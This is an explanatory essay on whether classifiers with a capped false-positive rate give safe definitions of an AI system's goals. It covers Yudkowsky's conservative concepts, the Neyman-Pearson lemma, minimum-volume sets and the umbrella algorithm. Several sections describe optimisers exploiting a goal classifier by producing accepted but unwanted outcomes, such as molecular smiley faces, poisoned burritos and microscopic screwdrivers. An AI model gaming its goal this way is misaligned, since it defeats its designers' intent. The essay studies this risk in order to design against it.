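# Do classifiers with a controlled false-positive rate give safe definitions of goal fulfilment?

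## Goals defined by a classifier, and the idea of a conservative concept

A goal classifier is a rule that decides whether an outcome, or a plan for bringing one about, fulfils a goal. Designers can use one to give an artificial intelligence (AI) system a goal that nobody can write down. Few people could define a burrito precisely, for example, but almost anyone can sort burritos from other things. A designer can therefore collect sorted examples, train a classifier on them, and instruct the system to produce something the classifier accepts. The danger is that the system produces something the classifier accepts but the designer would reject. Neyman-Pearson classification, a statistical method that caps how often a classifier accepts what it should reject, seems to reduce this danger, but whether it does depends on what a cautious definition of a goal must do.

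Class 1 contains the outcomes that fulfil the goal, and class 0 contains those that do not. A false positive, or type I error, is a class 0 outcome that the classifier accepts. A miss, or type II error, is a class 1 outcome that it rejects. Most trained models give each input a number, its score, and the classifier accepts the input if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. In the notation of *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on credit models, F₀(t) is the share of class 0 scoring at or below t, and F₁(t) is the same share for class 1. The false-positive rate at threshold t is then 1 − F₀(t), and the miss rate is F₁(t). If a classifier accepts 20 of 1,000 bad burritos and 700 of 1,000 good ones at one threshold, its false-positive rate is 2% and its miss rate is 30%. A higher threshold might lower the false-positive rate to 0.5% and raise the miss rate to 50%.

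An X-ray classifier is given images of whoever happens to be ill or injured, but a goal classifier is given candidates from an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for outcomes the classifier accepts. The optimiser may simply draw a hundred candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or it may use reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour over many trials to collect more reward.

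### Numbers, smiles and burritos

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, set out the idea of a conservative concept in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on Arbital, a website for collaborative explanations. A concept here is only a test of membership, which the LessWrong entry *concept 1* calls a "membership predicate".

A conservative concept is a definition that covers the known positive examples simply while accepting as little else as possible. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it accepts infinitely many numbers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" takes slightly longer to state and accepts nine, while "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" accepts seven.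 Both of these rules qualify as conservative concepts. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts just four numbers, but it is useless for anything except repeating the examples.

All four rules agree with all seven answers. They differ only on numbers nobody asked about, such as −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with 3 or 19 except that they are odd numbers.

The example represents an old dispute over an early proposal to give AI human values by training it on smiling faces as the sort of outcome to bring about. Yudkowsky objected that the simplest concept separating smiles from everything else in the training set might also cover microscopic smiley faces built out of molecules. A powerful optimiser would then make those, because it could make far more of them from the same matter. The proposal's defender, quoted in *Magical Categories*, replied that a competent classifier would recognise human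 expressions better than people do and would not mistake a tiny picture of a smile for a real one. *Magical Categories* answers that classifying new photographs based on old ones is a different task from telling two photographs apart, which a computer can do simply by comparing pixels.

Some arithmetic from *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* shows why sorting is so much harder. If objects differ in forty yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a trillion possible objects. A concept can include or exclude each of them, so there are more than two to the trillionth power possible concepts. Each new labelled example eliminates half of the remaining concepts, so ten examples divide the total by only 1,024, which leaves far too many to identify the right one. A learner therefore needs some other basis for choosing among them. Ordinary machine learning relies heavily on a preference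 for simple rules, and conservatism adds a preference for narrow ones.

Yudkowsky's burrito problem shows how the second preference might help. After seeing five burritos and five non-burritos, an AI has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Arbital's *By Tag* index summarizes the task as drawing a boundary around "burrito" that is fairly simple and admits as few instances as possible. If none of the five non-burritos contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the examples might not exclude a burrito that does. The designer can add such a burrito to the negative examples, but the rule might still admit one containing ricin or, once ricin is covered too, the radioactive isotope iodine-131.

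A designer who uses positive examples does not need this list. Five edible burritos contain no ricin, whether or not the designer has heard of it, so a narrow enough boundary around them excludes burritos that contain ricin. The boundary must still be wide enough to include a sixth burrito that does not match any of the five molecule for molecule. It must also be drawn around the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one.

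Yudkowsky extends the idea from outcomes to plans. A conservative plan for making a burrito would be to buy ingredients at a shop and cook them, rather than build nanomachinery to assemble it. If an unusual step seems better on other grounds, the system can flag it for the user to check. He does not offer any of this as a full solution. A strong optimiser might search the narrow concept for the member that is most extreme in some other respect, and he leaves open whether even a simple, conservative concept would contain dangerous members.

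### Neither the simplest concept nor the smallest

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), moved the problem closer to working machine learning. They imagine showing a system detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest description of a screwdriver may include extremely small ones, which are cheaper and easier to produce. They draw on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimisation often drives the others to extreme values. This can happen to size if the classifier's score ignores it.

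The smallest possible concept fails in the opposite way. It contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and since the system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it cannot make anything that counts as a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues want a concept that is neither the simplest nor the smallest possible, and that leads the system to make "a pretty average screwdriver".

They find problems with each of the obvious ways to get a conservative concept. The most direct is to train a classifier and build whatever object it accepts with the highest confidence. But the training set needs negative examples that represent the ones the classifier will meet in use, and the edge cases that an optimiser finds are often poorly represented. Designers can add adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make the classifier err. However, people find the weirdest objects hard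 to label, and neural networks trained on many adversarial examples were still fooled by others.

Another method uses one system to make objects and a second to distinguish them from the real examples. The second system may detect differences that the first cannot remove. If the first lacks the exact shade of paint used on the original handles, every new screwdriver fails, much as it would under the smallest concept. A third method extracts the important features of the examples and generates objects that match on those features alone. The extraction step may also have adversarial examples.

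Taylor and colleagues say they do not know what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share something real beyond people's intuitions about cases. This doubt is serious because simplicity and narrowness conflict, and the examples do not determine how much of one to give up for the other. Even Yudkowsky's seven numbers allow two conservative answers, and no label settles whether 9 belongs. Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), aims instead to extend a concept such as "hot dog" sensibly to unfamiliar cases, such as a new combination of sausage and bread. A conservative concept would reject the new combination and risk excluding a real hot dog.

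### Is it just a classifier that avoids false positives?

A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether a conservative concept boundary could fairly be described as a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple. Yudkowsky objected that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the description is uninformative until someone specifies how. His deeper objection was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. In that case, the data lack the information about what the user meant, and finding the simplest way to separate the labelled cases will not recover it. The system has to stay very close to the positive examples instead.

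The answer was that false positives trade off against misses, and that a user may want a classifier that strongly favors avoiding one kind of error over the other. A commenter then asked: if generic techniques that prioritize avoiding false positives already exist, shouldn't we expect them to find a conservative concept boundary by default? Such techniques do exist, including the Neyman-Pearson rule.

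One reply in *All of Eric Rogstad's Comments + Replies* was that classifiers trained on adversarial examples may already be finding more conservative boundaries. Rogstad cited research in which such training made a model's weights more localised and easier to interpret. This is weak evidence, because we can't tell from those properties how many unseen cases a classifier would accept.

Another commenter wrote the idea down as a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

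loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false-positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (miss rate) + λ × (regularisation)

Regularisation is a penalty on complicated rules, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to simplicity relative to accuracy. The factor of 100 penalises false positives severely. A classifier that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero and a miss rate of one, so its error penalty is 1 − λ. Any classifier with a false-positive rate above 1% has a larger error penalty, however few successes it misses. The commenter added that if conservative concepts involve anything further, it should come through ambiguity detection and "KWIK learning".

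We can test the formula on Yudkowsky's seven numbers. The rule "all odd numbers" accepts none of 4, 14 and 28 and rejects none of 3, 5, 13 and 19. Both error rates are zero, which leaves only the regularisation term, so the simplest rule has the lowest loss. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million changes nothing, because it multiplies zero. On these data, the formula selects the rule that conservatism was supposed to rule out, despite the heavy penalty. The result would differ if the examples also included 21 and 9⁹⁹⁹ labelled "out". But somebody would have to think of including them, and the burrito problem arose because nobody can think of every poison.

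KWIK stands for "knows what it knows". As Taylor and colleagues explain it, a KWIK learner keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible given the labels, and classifies an input only when all of them agree. Otherwise it abstains, which means it declines to classify the input and asks a person. They illustrate why this is needed with a parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did excellently on the photographs, but it had learned to detect brightness, because the Soviet tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. A KWIK learner that held both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would have asked about an American tank in sunshine, because the two hypotheses would have disagreed.

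Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. In the numbers example, with the first three rules as hypotheses, 7, 11 and 17 become new members, and 9, 15 and 21 are referred to a person. Adding the fourth rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", leaves no new members. How narrow the concept is therefore depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. The useful guarantees also require that one of those hypotheses be correct.

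The forum post *Ambiguity Detection* encourages narrow classes by adding a penalty to the loss for the share of the input space that a classifier assigns to any class other than "unknown". The penalty applies even in regions with no labelled examples, which a count of labelled errors cannot cover. The drawback is that training may misclassify a few known examples rather than extend the boundary to include them.

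The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed something closer to the commenter's view. Christiano (2016), in *To me, the most natural way*, suggested taking a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making the thing most likely to be a burrito, as opposed to the thing that is most burrito-like. That amounts to choosing the object with the smallest chance of being a false positive. Yudkowsky was not sure it would give a narrow concept. Suppose the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones fresh. The object with the highest probability might then be fresher than any real burrito, pushed far along the one dimension that separated the examples. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would prevent this if it were in the mixture, and Yudkowsky granted that with enough hypotheses the two approaches might coincide in practice. (Whether anyone can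 build a good enough judge of burritos is a separate dispute, which Christiano opened three days later in *It seems critical to distin...* (2016).)

"Conservative" has two meanings in these exchanges. A goal classifier can be conservative because it accepts failures at a low rate, which depends on which failures one counts, or because it accepts only what lies close to known successes. A classifier can be conservative in either sense without being conservative in the other. "All odd numbers" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28 but extends to infinity, while a tight boundary around five good burritos from one kitchen may still include a spoiled one from the same kitchen. Statistical theory offers firm control over the rate, but whether a classifier built for that purpose also tends to stay near the known successes depends on the shape of the region that the Neyman-Pearson rule accepts.

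## The Neyman-Pearson rule and the shape of the region it accepts

The rule comes from the theory of hypothesis testing, in which a statistician decides from data whether to reject a hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that probability theory alone could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would rarely go wrong over many uses, though it would not show whether a hypothesis was true in any single case. Likewise, a goal classifier that follows the rule with a false-positive rate of 5% wrongly accepts about 5% of class 0 outcomes in the long run, but that rate doesn't show whether the burrito on the table is one of the errors.

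### The constrained problem and its solution

Let P0 be the distribution of class 0 outcomes and P1 the distribution of class 1 outcomes. Their densities, p0(x) and p1(x), measure how heavily each distribution concentrates around an outcome x. Choosing a classifier amounts to choosing a region A, the set of outcomes it accepts. The false-positive rate is then P0(A), the probability that a class 0 outcome falls in A, and the miss rate is 1 − P1(A). The user names α, the highest tolerable false-positive rate, and the problem is:

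minimise 1 − P1(A), subject to P0(A) ≤ α

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, call the solution the NP oracle classifier, because only an oracle would know both distributions exactly. (Setting a threshold from a finite sample is a separate problem, which their umbrella algorithm addresses.)

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the solution is to accept x when the density ratio p1(x)/p0(x) exceeds a constant k, chosen so that P0(A) equals α.

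Suppose four kitchens make all the burritos. North makes 40% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, East makes 30% and 4%, South makes 20% and 15%, and West makes 10% and 80%. The Neyman-Pearson rule accepts kitchens in order of the ratio of the first percentage to the second, until the false-positive rate reaches α. The ratio is 40 for North, 7.5 for East, and far lower for South and West. If α is 5%, the rule accepts everything from North and East. This misses 30% of the good burritos, and no other choice of kitchens misses fewer without exceeding α.

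The general proof is hardly longer. Let A be the region where p1 exceeds k times p0, with P0(A) = α, and let B be any rival region with P0(B) ≤ α. Set aside the outcomes that lie in both. What remains of A lies where p1 > k·p0, and what remains of B lies where p1 ≤ k·p0. The remainder of B also has no more P0-probability than the remainder of A, because B as a whole has no more than A. Therefore:

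P1(B outside A) ≤ k·P0(B outside A) ≤ k·P0(A outside B) ≤ P1(A outside B)

Adding the shared part back to both ends gives P1(B) ≤ P1(A), so B misses at least as many successes as A. The proof works for distributions of any shape in any number of dimensions, and it does not depend on where A lies or how far it extends.

### Total error and weighted penalties

Most classifiers are instead designed to make as few errors as possible overall. If π0 and π1 are the shares of the two classes in the population, the total error is π0 × (false-positive rate) + π1 × (miss rate). The rule that minimizes this error also accepts x when the density ratio exceeds a constant, but the constant is π0/π1, so the class shares determine the false-positive rate and the user cannot choose it.

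Suppose each outcome is a single number. Failures (class 0) follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and successes (class 1) follow N(2,1), the same curve centred on 2. Tong and colleagues use this pair in a simulation. If the classes are equally common, the rule with the lowest total error accepts every number above 1, and both error rates are 16%. If nine-tenths of the failures are then deleted at random, the cut-off falls to −0.15 and the false-positive rate rises to 56%, even though the remaining failures still follow N(0,1).

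Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, met this problem when separating posts about real strikes (their class 0) from noise on Sina Weibo, a Chinese blogging platform where censors delete many of the strike posts. Five ordinary classification methods wrongly discarded between 66.7% and 100% of the strike posts, while Neyman-Pearson versions with α set at 20% discarded between 15.3% and 19.6%. The cap still holds under this sort of distortion because random deletion changes how many class 0 examples there are without changing what they are like. This is an advantage for a goal classifier, because the class shares in its training data usually depend on how somebody collected the examples. Yudkowsky's AI, for instance, sees five burritos and five non-burritos, although far fewer than half of all objects are burritos.

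Cost-sensitive learning minimises c0 × (false-positive rate) + c1 × (miss rate), where the user sets the costs c0 and c1 of the two errors. Its best rule accepts x when the density ratio exceeds c0/c1. Li, Tong and Li (2020) note in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* that the two approaches correspond one to one when the distributions are known, with a matching pair of costs for each α. The loss that a commenter proposed for conservative concepts is cost-sensitive learning, with a factor of 100 on false positives, plus a preference for simple rules.

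A user cannot tell from the cost ratio alone what false-positive rate it will produce. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), a cost ratio of 100 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.05% and a miss rate of 90%. A user who wanted a 5% false-positive rate would need a ratio of about 3.6, and could find that ratio only from the two distributions. The ratio alone does give an upper bound: if p1 exceeds 100 times p0 throughout the accepted region, P0 of that region cannot exceed 1%. But this bound is about twenty times the actual rate here, and it applies only to the exact optimum, which a trained classifier is not guaranteed to reach. The costs themselves may also be hard to set. Li and colleagues give the example of telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, an error to which nobody can ethically assign a cost.

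Users often train classifiers with many different error penalties and keep one whose false-positive rate on held-out data is below their target. Li and colleagues tested this procedure with a target of 10%, using four classification methods on three kinds of simulated data. Each run had 1,000 training examples, and they estimated the true false-positive rate from a million more. With gradient boosting on bell-curve data, the true rate exceeded 10% in 82.5% of 200 runs. It exceeded 10% in at least 19.5% of runs for nine of the twelve combinations of method and data, and in no runs for the other three. A measured rate below the target therefore doesn't assure users of this procedure that the true rate is also below it.

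### Which outcomes the rule accepts

Unlike the alternatives, then, the Neyman-Pearson rule controls the false-positive rate. A one-dimensional example is the easiest way to see whether it also keeps a goal classifier close to the known successes. We keep class 0 as N(0,1), α at 5% and the mean of class 1 at 2, and vary only the standard deviation of class 1, which measures how widely successes spread around their mean.

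| Standard deviation of class 1 | Numbers accepted | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Is 1,000 accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as class 0) | above 1.645 | 5% | 36% | yes |
| 0.5 (narrower) | 1.64 to 3.69 | 5% | 24% | no |
| 2 (wider) | above 1.66 or below −2.99 | 5% | 43% | yes |

When the spreads are equal, the density ratio is e^(2x − 2), which grows without limit as x increases. At x = 1,000 it is about 10^868, so the rule accepts 1,000 by a far wider margin than it accepts 2, the most typical success. Yet successes near 1,000 practically never occur. The density p1(1,000) is around 10^−216,280, and the ratio is enormous only because p0(1,000) is smaller still. An optimiser that maximised the ratio would make x as large as it could.

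The narrower class 1 gives the kind of region a conservative concept needs. Past some point, successes become rare faster than failures do, so the ratio falls and the accepted interval has an upper end. But the ratio peaks at an outcome of 2.67, which is 1.33 standard deviations above the average success, so even here the top-scoring outcome is unusual and shifted away from the failures. This is a mild form of the problem Yudkowsky raised when he objected to Christiano's proposal because the object most likely to be a burrito might be fresher than any real one.

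When class 1 has the wider spread, the rule accepts both tails. A value of −3 is five units from the average success and three from the average failure, and most successes lie on the other side of the failures. The rule still accepts it, because a value that extreme is more likely to come from the class with the wider spread. Neyman and Pearson found the same three patterns for samples of many measurements. Depending on the spreads, their best region was one side of a flat boundary, the inside of a sphere or the outside of one.

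All three regions in the table satisfy the cap, because P0 puts almost no probability far from zero. The chance that a class 0 outcome exceeds 10 is about 8 × 10^−24, so the false-positive rate is effectively the same whether the classifier accepts those numbers or rejects them. The miss rate hardly depends on them either. Making the equal-spread rule reject everything above 10 would raise it by less than one part in a quadrillion. Staying near the known successes would therefore barely raise the miss rate here, but the Neyman-Pearson problem contains no term that favours doing so.

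Small changes in the distributions can also reverse how the rule classifies distant outcomes. If the standard deviation of class 1 is 0.99 instead of 1, the rule rejects everything above about 199. If it is 1.01, the rule accepts everything above about 1.645 and everything below about −201. A standard deviation estimated from a thousand examples is typically off by about 2%, so a designer with a thousand recorded successes could easily end up with either rule, even though the two would agree almost perfectly near the data.

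Neyman and Pearson also considered distributions with limited ranges. Suppose failures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and successes between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule always accepts the numbers from 1 to 1.5, because no failures occur there. Between 0.5 and 1 the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the rule can accept any part of that stretch that contains 5% of the failures, and every choice gives the same miss rate. Above 1.5 both densities are zero, so the ratio is undefined and accepting or rejecting is equally optimal. If nobody has ever made a burrito containing ricin, good or bad, then such a burrito is like a number above 1.5, and the lemma gives no reason to reject it.

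None of this was a defect for Neyman and Pearson's purpose. They wrote that if an error is unavoidable, "it does not matter on which sample we make it", since only the frequency of errors counts. They added in a footnote that if the user keeps the samples on one side of the boundary for some purpose and discards the rest, other ideas of value may come in, and the problem is no longer simply one of telling hypotheses apart. This applies to a goal classifier, because a system will go on to build what the classifier accepts.

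### Covering the successes with the least volume

Yudkowsky asked for a boundary that admits as few instances as possible. The Neyman-Pearson problem does not count instances. It counts failures, weighted by how often P0 produces them, so a vast region that P0 almost never reaches is nearly free. Statisticians who study anomaly detection, the task of spotting observations unlike the usual ones, work on a problem that is much closer to Yudkowsky's. They look for a minimum-volume set, which Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define as the smallest region that captures at least a given share of a distribution. For a share β of the successes, the problem is:

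minimise μ(A), subject to P1(A) ≥ β

Here μ is a reference measure, which assigns sizes to regions and is usually ordinary length, area or volume. Under mild conditions the solution accepts x when p1(x) exceeds a constant. This is in effect the density-ratio rule with p0 replaced by a uniform density. Scott and Nowak state that when μ is a probability distribution, the minimum-volume set is a region that the best Neyman-Pearson test between P1 and μ picks out.

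For N(2,1), the shortest region that contains 64% of successes runs from 1.09 to 2.91. It has the same miss rate as the Neyman-Pearson rule and rejects the value 1,000, as a conservative concept should. However, it accepts 14% of class 0, nearly three times the cap, because it is defined using only the distribution of successes.

A designer can impose both conditions. Suppose the region must be as short as possible while containing at least 60% of successes and at most 5% of failures. If failures follow N(0,1) and successes follow N(2,1), the region is the interval from about 1.64 to 3.76. The miss rate rises only from 36% to 40%, and the region shrinks from infinite length to about two units. In this small example at least, the two meanings of "conservative" are compatible.

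Ordinary classifiers can also find such regions in practice. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, label the real observations as positive, draw artificial ones at random from μ, label those as negative, and train a classifier to separate the two. Practitioners already used a similar method as a rule of thumb, and Steinwart and colleagues proved that, with the right weighting of the two groups, a classifier approaches the lowest possible error exactly when its accepted region approaches the region where the density exceeds the chosen level. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, used artificial negatives to turn the minimum-volume problem into Neyman-Pearson classification. The designer of a goal classifier could likewise add random outcomes to the known failures, so that the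 classifier is penalised for accepting a large region even where no real failure has occurred.

However, somebody has to choose μ. Steinwart and colleagues emphasise that μ is part of what defines an anomaly, and that many popular methods assume a uniform μ without stating it. For the system that might make microscopic screwdrivers, suppose that possible lengths run from a thousandth of a millimetre to 30 centimetres. If μ is uniform over length, screwdrivers shorter than a millimetre occupy about 0.3% of the space, and a classifier can include them for almost no penalty. If μ is uniform over the logarithm of length, so that each tenfold increase counts equally, the same screwdrivers occupy 55%. The examples do not determine which scale is right. A designer who already worried about tiny screwdrivers would choose the second, but safety would then depend on the designer's foresight again,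 as it did when someone had to think of each poison.

Minimum-volume sets are also hard to learn when outcomes have many features. Scott and Nowak prove that, for regions with reasonably regular boundaries, the error of one of their methods shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. This is close to the best rate any method can achieve. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples with two features, and about a million times as many with twenty. The method needs fewer examples if most features are irrelevant to the boundary, even if nobody specifies in advance which ones matter. But a 3D scan of a screwdriver has a great many features, and it is far from obvious that only a few of them matter to whether the object is a screwdriver.

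Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building volume directly into training. His post *Open Category Classification* develops the penalty that *Ambiguity Detection* places on V, the share of possible inputs that a classifier does not label "unknown". Turner rescales V before adding it to the training loss, because the raw proportion would be negligible compared with the other terms.

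Computing V is easy for a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of simple tests, because one can count the inputs that satisfy the tests on each path. For neural networks, Turner suggests first compressing each image into a short list of coordinates. A search would then move inwards along many lines, stopping on each when the classifier first answers something other than "unknown". The stopping points trace the outer surface of the accepted region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so Turner argues that the interior can be ignored. The number of lines still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

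A commenter on *Ambiguity Detection* objected that the idea did not deal with adversarially chosen examples. Points near the centre of the "dog" region in the compressed space might often turn out not to be dogs when converted back into images. A small volume in one description of the world may therefore contain many different things in another.

Even if V were measured exactly, a concept with a small V could still contain many dangerous designs. Suppose 100 yes-or-no choices specify a design, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible designs. A classifier that accepts only one design in a million has a very small volume by most standards, but it still accepts about 10^24 designs. If one in a billion of those is dangerous, the concept contains about 10^15 dangerous designs, and an optimiser has to find only one of them.

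## The umbrella algorithm: a threshold with a certified false-positive rate

To apply the Neyman-Pearson rule, a designer must know both distributions exactly. In practice, the designer has only a finite sample of failures, and can only estimate how many future failures a threshold will let through. The umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues uses such a sample to set the threshold. The designer chooses a cap α and a small probability δ, and the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produces a classifier with a true false-positive rate above α is at most δ.

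Earlier methods gave similar guarantees under tighter restrictions. They estimated the density ratio directly, which worked only when the features were few or independent of one another, and their error bounds either required very large samples or made the threshold higher than necessary. The umbrella algorithm works with any classification method that produces a score, from logistic regression to neural networks.

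### From a collection of failures to a threshold

Suppose a designer has 118 bad burritos and several hundred good ones, and sets both α and δ to 5%. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the bad burritos at random into two halves of 59.
2. Train a scoring model on the first half together with all the good burritos.
3. Score the second half with the trained model. These n = 59 held-out failures are the calibration data.
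4. Sort their scores from lowest to highest, and write T(k) for the score at rank k.
5. For each rank k, compute v(k), the sum over j from k to n of C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
6. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and accept a new burrito only if its score exceeds T(k).

The quantity v(k) is an upper bound on the probability that the threshold T(k) has a true false-positive rate above α. It falls as k rises, but a higher threshold makes the classifier miss more successes, so the algorithm chooses the lowest rank for which v(k) is small enough. With 59 held-out failures, v(58) is 20% and v(59) is 4.8%, so only the top rank qualifies. The classifier therefore accepts a burrito only if it scores higher than all 59 bad ones.

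The formula for v(k) does not depend on the scores, so the designer can compute the rank before training anything. The designer can also repeat the procedure with several random splits and accept whatever at least half of the resulting classifiers accept. In simulations by Tong and colleagues, this kept the false-positive rate under control and reduced the average miss rate and its variability, but their proof covers only a single split.

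### Why the bound holds

The proof is by counting. Let q be the score below which a share 1 − α of all class 0 outcomes fall (the 95th percentile when α is 5%), and suppose for now that scores never tie. A threshold has a false-positive rate above α exactly when it is below q. The threshold T(k) is below q exactly when at least k of the n held-out scores are.

Each held-out score independently has a probability of 1 − α of lying below q, so the number of scores below q has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α. T(k) breaks the cap when k or more scores lie below q, which happens with probability v(k). We can calculate v(k) without knowing q. If scores can tie, the probability of a violation can be lower than v(k) but not higher.

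The argument assumes nothing about the model except that it assigns scores, so the guarantee holds even for a model that scores burritos at random. With n = 59, such a model would accept about one burrito in sixty, whether good or bad, and so would miss about 98% of successes.

The argument requires the held-out failures to be independent draws from one distribution, P0, and the guarantee applies to further draws from P0. Fifty-nine photographs of the same bad burrito count as one independent draw. Tong and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method.

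The held-out failures must also play no part in training. A model can memorise the failures it trains on and give them unusually low scores, which would make a threshold based on those scores too low. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) explains that the bound fails if the scoring model is trained on all the class 0 data, because the scores are no longer independent.

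### How many failures the designer needs

The highest rank gives the safest threshold available, and its bound is v(n) = (1 − α)^n. If that still exceeds δ, no rank qualifies. The designer therefore needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

held-out failures. For α = δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the minimum is 59. It is 29 for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 45 for α = 5% and δ = 10%. (The preprint by Tong and colleagues prints these last two values the wrong way round.)

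A strict cap requires far more data than a high level of confidence. With δ at 5%, the minimum is roughly 3/α failures: 299 for a cap of 1%, 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%, and about three million for a cap of one in a million. With α at 5%, 270 failures are enough even for a δ of one in a million. The designer of a goal classifier who fears dangerous failures wants a very small α, but somebody has to find or produce each failure used for calibration, and then label it.

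A designer who has only the minimum of 59 held-out failures gets a valid threshold, but one that is usually stricter than necessary. A new failure ranked with those 59 is equally likely to take any of the sixty places, so it ranks above all the others with probability 1/60. The true false-positive rate therefore averages 1.7%, a third of what the designer was willing to tolerate. *DIPBox* (2026), a test for datasets regenerated from other datasets, relies on the same ranking argument. The true rate varies a good deal between calibration draws. Half of them give a rate below 1.2%, about one in twenty gives a rate above 5%, and one in 500 gives a rate above 10%.

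The threshold can be lower with more data, as the table shows for α = δ = 5%. The last column uses the earlier example, in which failures follow N(0,1), successes follow N(2,1), and the best possible rule misses 36% of successes.

| Held-out failures | Most that may score above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Miss rate at that false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 55% |
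| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 52% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 37% |

The minimum also assumes that the designer calibrates only one model. Suppose someone calibrates twenty models on the same 59 failures and keeps whichever accepts the most good burritos. Each model has a 4.8% chance of exceeding the cap, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 97%. The selection may also favour models that exceed the cap, since a threshold that is too low accepts more of everything. Setting δ to 0.25% for each model brings the overall risk back to 5% but raises the minimum from 59 failures to 117. *DIPBox* has a similar problem when it combines several metrics, because the combination can have a higher false-positive probability than any one of them.

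### Simulated data and mass killings

A simpler method is to choose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the known failures exceed. Tong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 outcomes divided about equally between N(0,1) and N(2,1), using the outcome itself as the score. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate below 5%. The umbrella algorithm met the target in at least 95% of the data sets.

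The formula for v(k) shows why the simple method often breaks the cap. With 500 failures, the simple method lets 25 of them score above the threshold, and such a threshold has a 55% chance of breaking the cap. The umbrella algorithm lets only 16 through. With a larger sample, the simple method's false-positive rate would be closer to 5%, but it would still exceed 5% about half the time. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a threshold calculated by plugging estimates into the formula for the ideal threshold is too low about half the time, however accurate the estimates.

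Common refinements do not solve this problem. Tong and colleagues also tried five-fold cross-validation, which measures the error on each fifth of the data and averages the results, but it again met the target only about half the time. They then chose thresholds from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, using separate test data. About 30% of those classifiers exceeded the cap. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) still suggests computing an ROC curve on test samples and taking the best threshold whose measured false-positive rate is at most α.

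Tong and colleagues also applied their algorithm to records from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. The task was to predict from 32 variables whether a state-led mass killing would begin in the following year. Overlooking a mass killing is the worse error, so they made the killings class 0, which had only 60 of the 6,365 records.

Holding out half of the 60 leaves 30 for calibration. With so few, the lowest cap the algorithm can certify is 9.5% at δ = 5%, or 7.4% at δ = 10%. Tong and colleagues compared three methods and got the best results with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They suggested α = 20% and δ = 10% for analysts who could accept a miss rate of up to 40%. On data of this size, a 40% miss rate means about 2,500 false alarms, and the classifier may still dismiss one mass killing in five. The guarantee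 also requires the records to be independent, which they probably aren't if some describe the same country in neighbouring years.

This example has much in common with a goal classifier for dangerous outcomes. The most important failures are rare, and nobody can ethically produce more of them. Ordinary classification would also give them little weight, because a rule that never predicts a killing is right 99% of the time.

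### Why nothing comparable holds for misses

The umbrella algorithm certifies the false-positive rate but not the miss rate. The miss rate can be raised by the threshold's safety margin, which shrinks as the calibration data grow, and by the scoring model, which may rank outcomes badly. Without assumptions about the distributions, no amount of data guarantees that a given training method will come close to the best ranking, which orders outcomes by their density ratio. Tong and colleagues therefore claim only that, for a given model and set of held-out failures, their threshold misses as few successes as the false-positive constraint permits.

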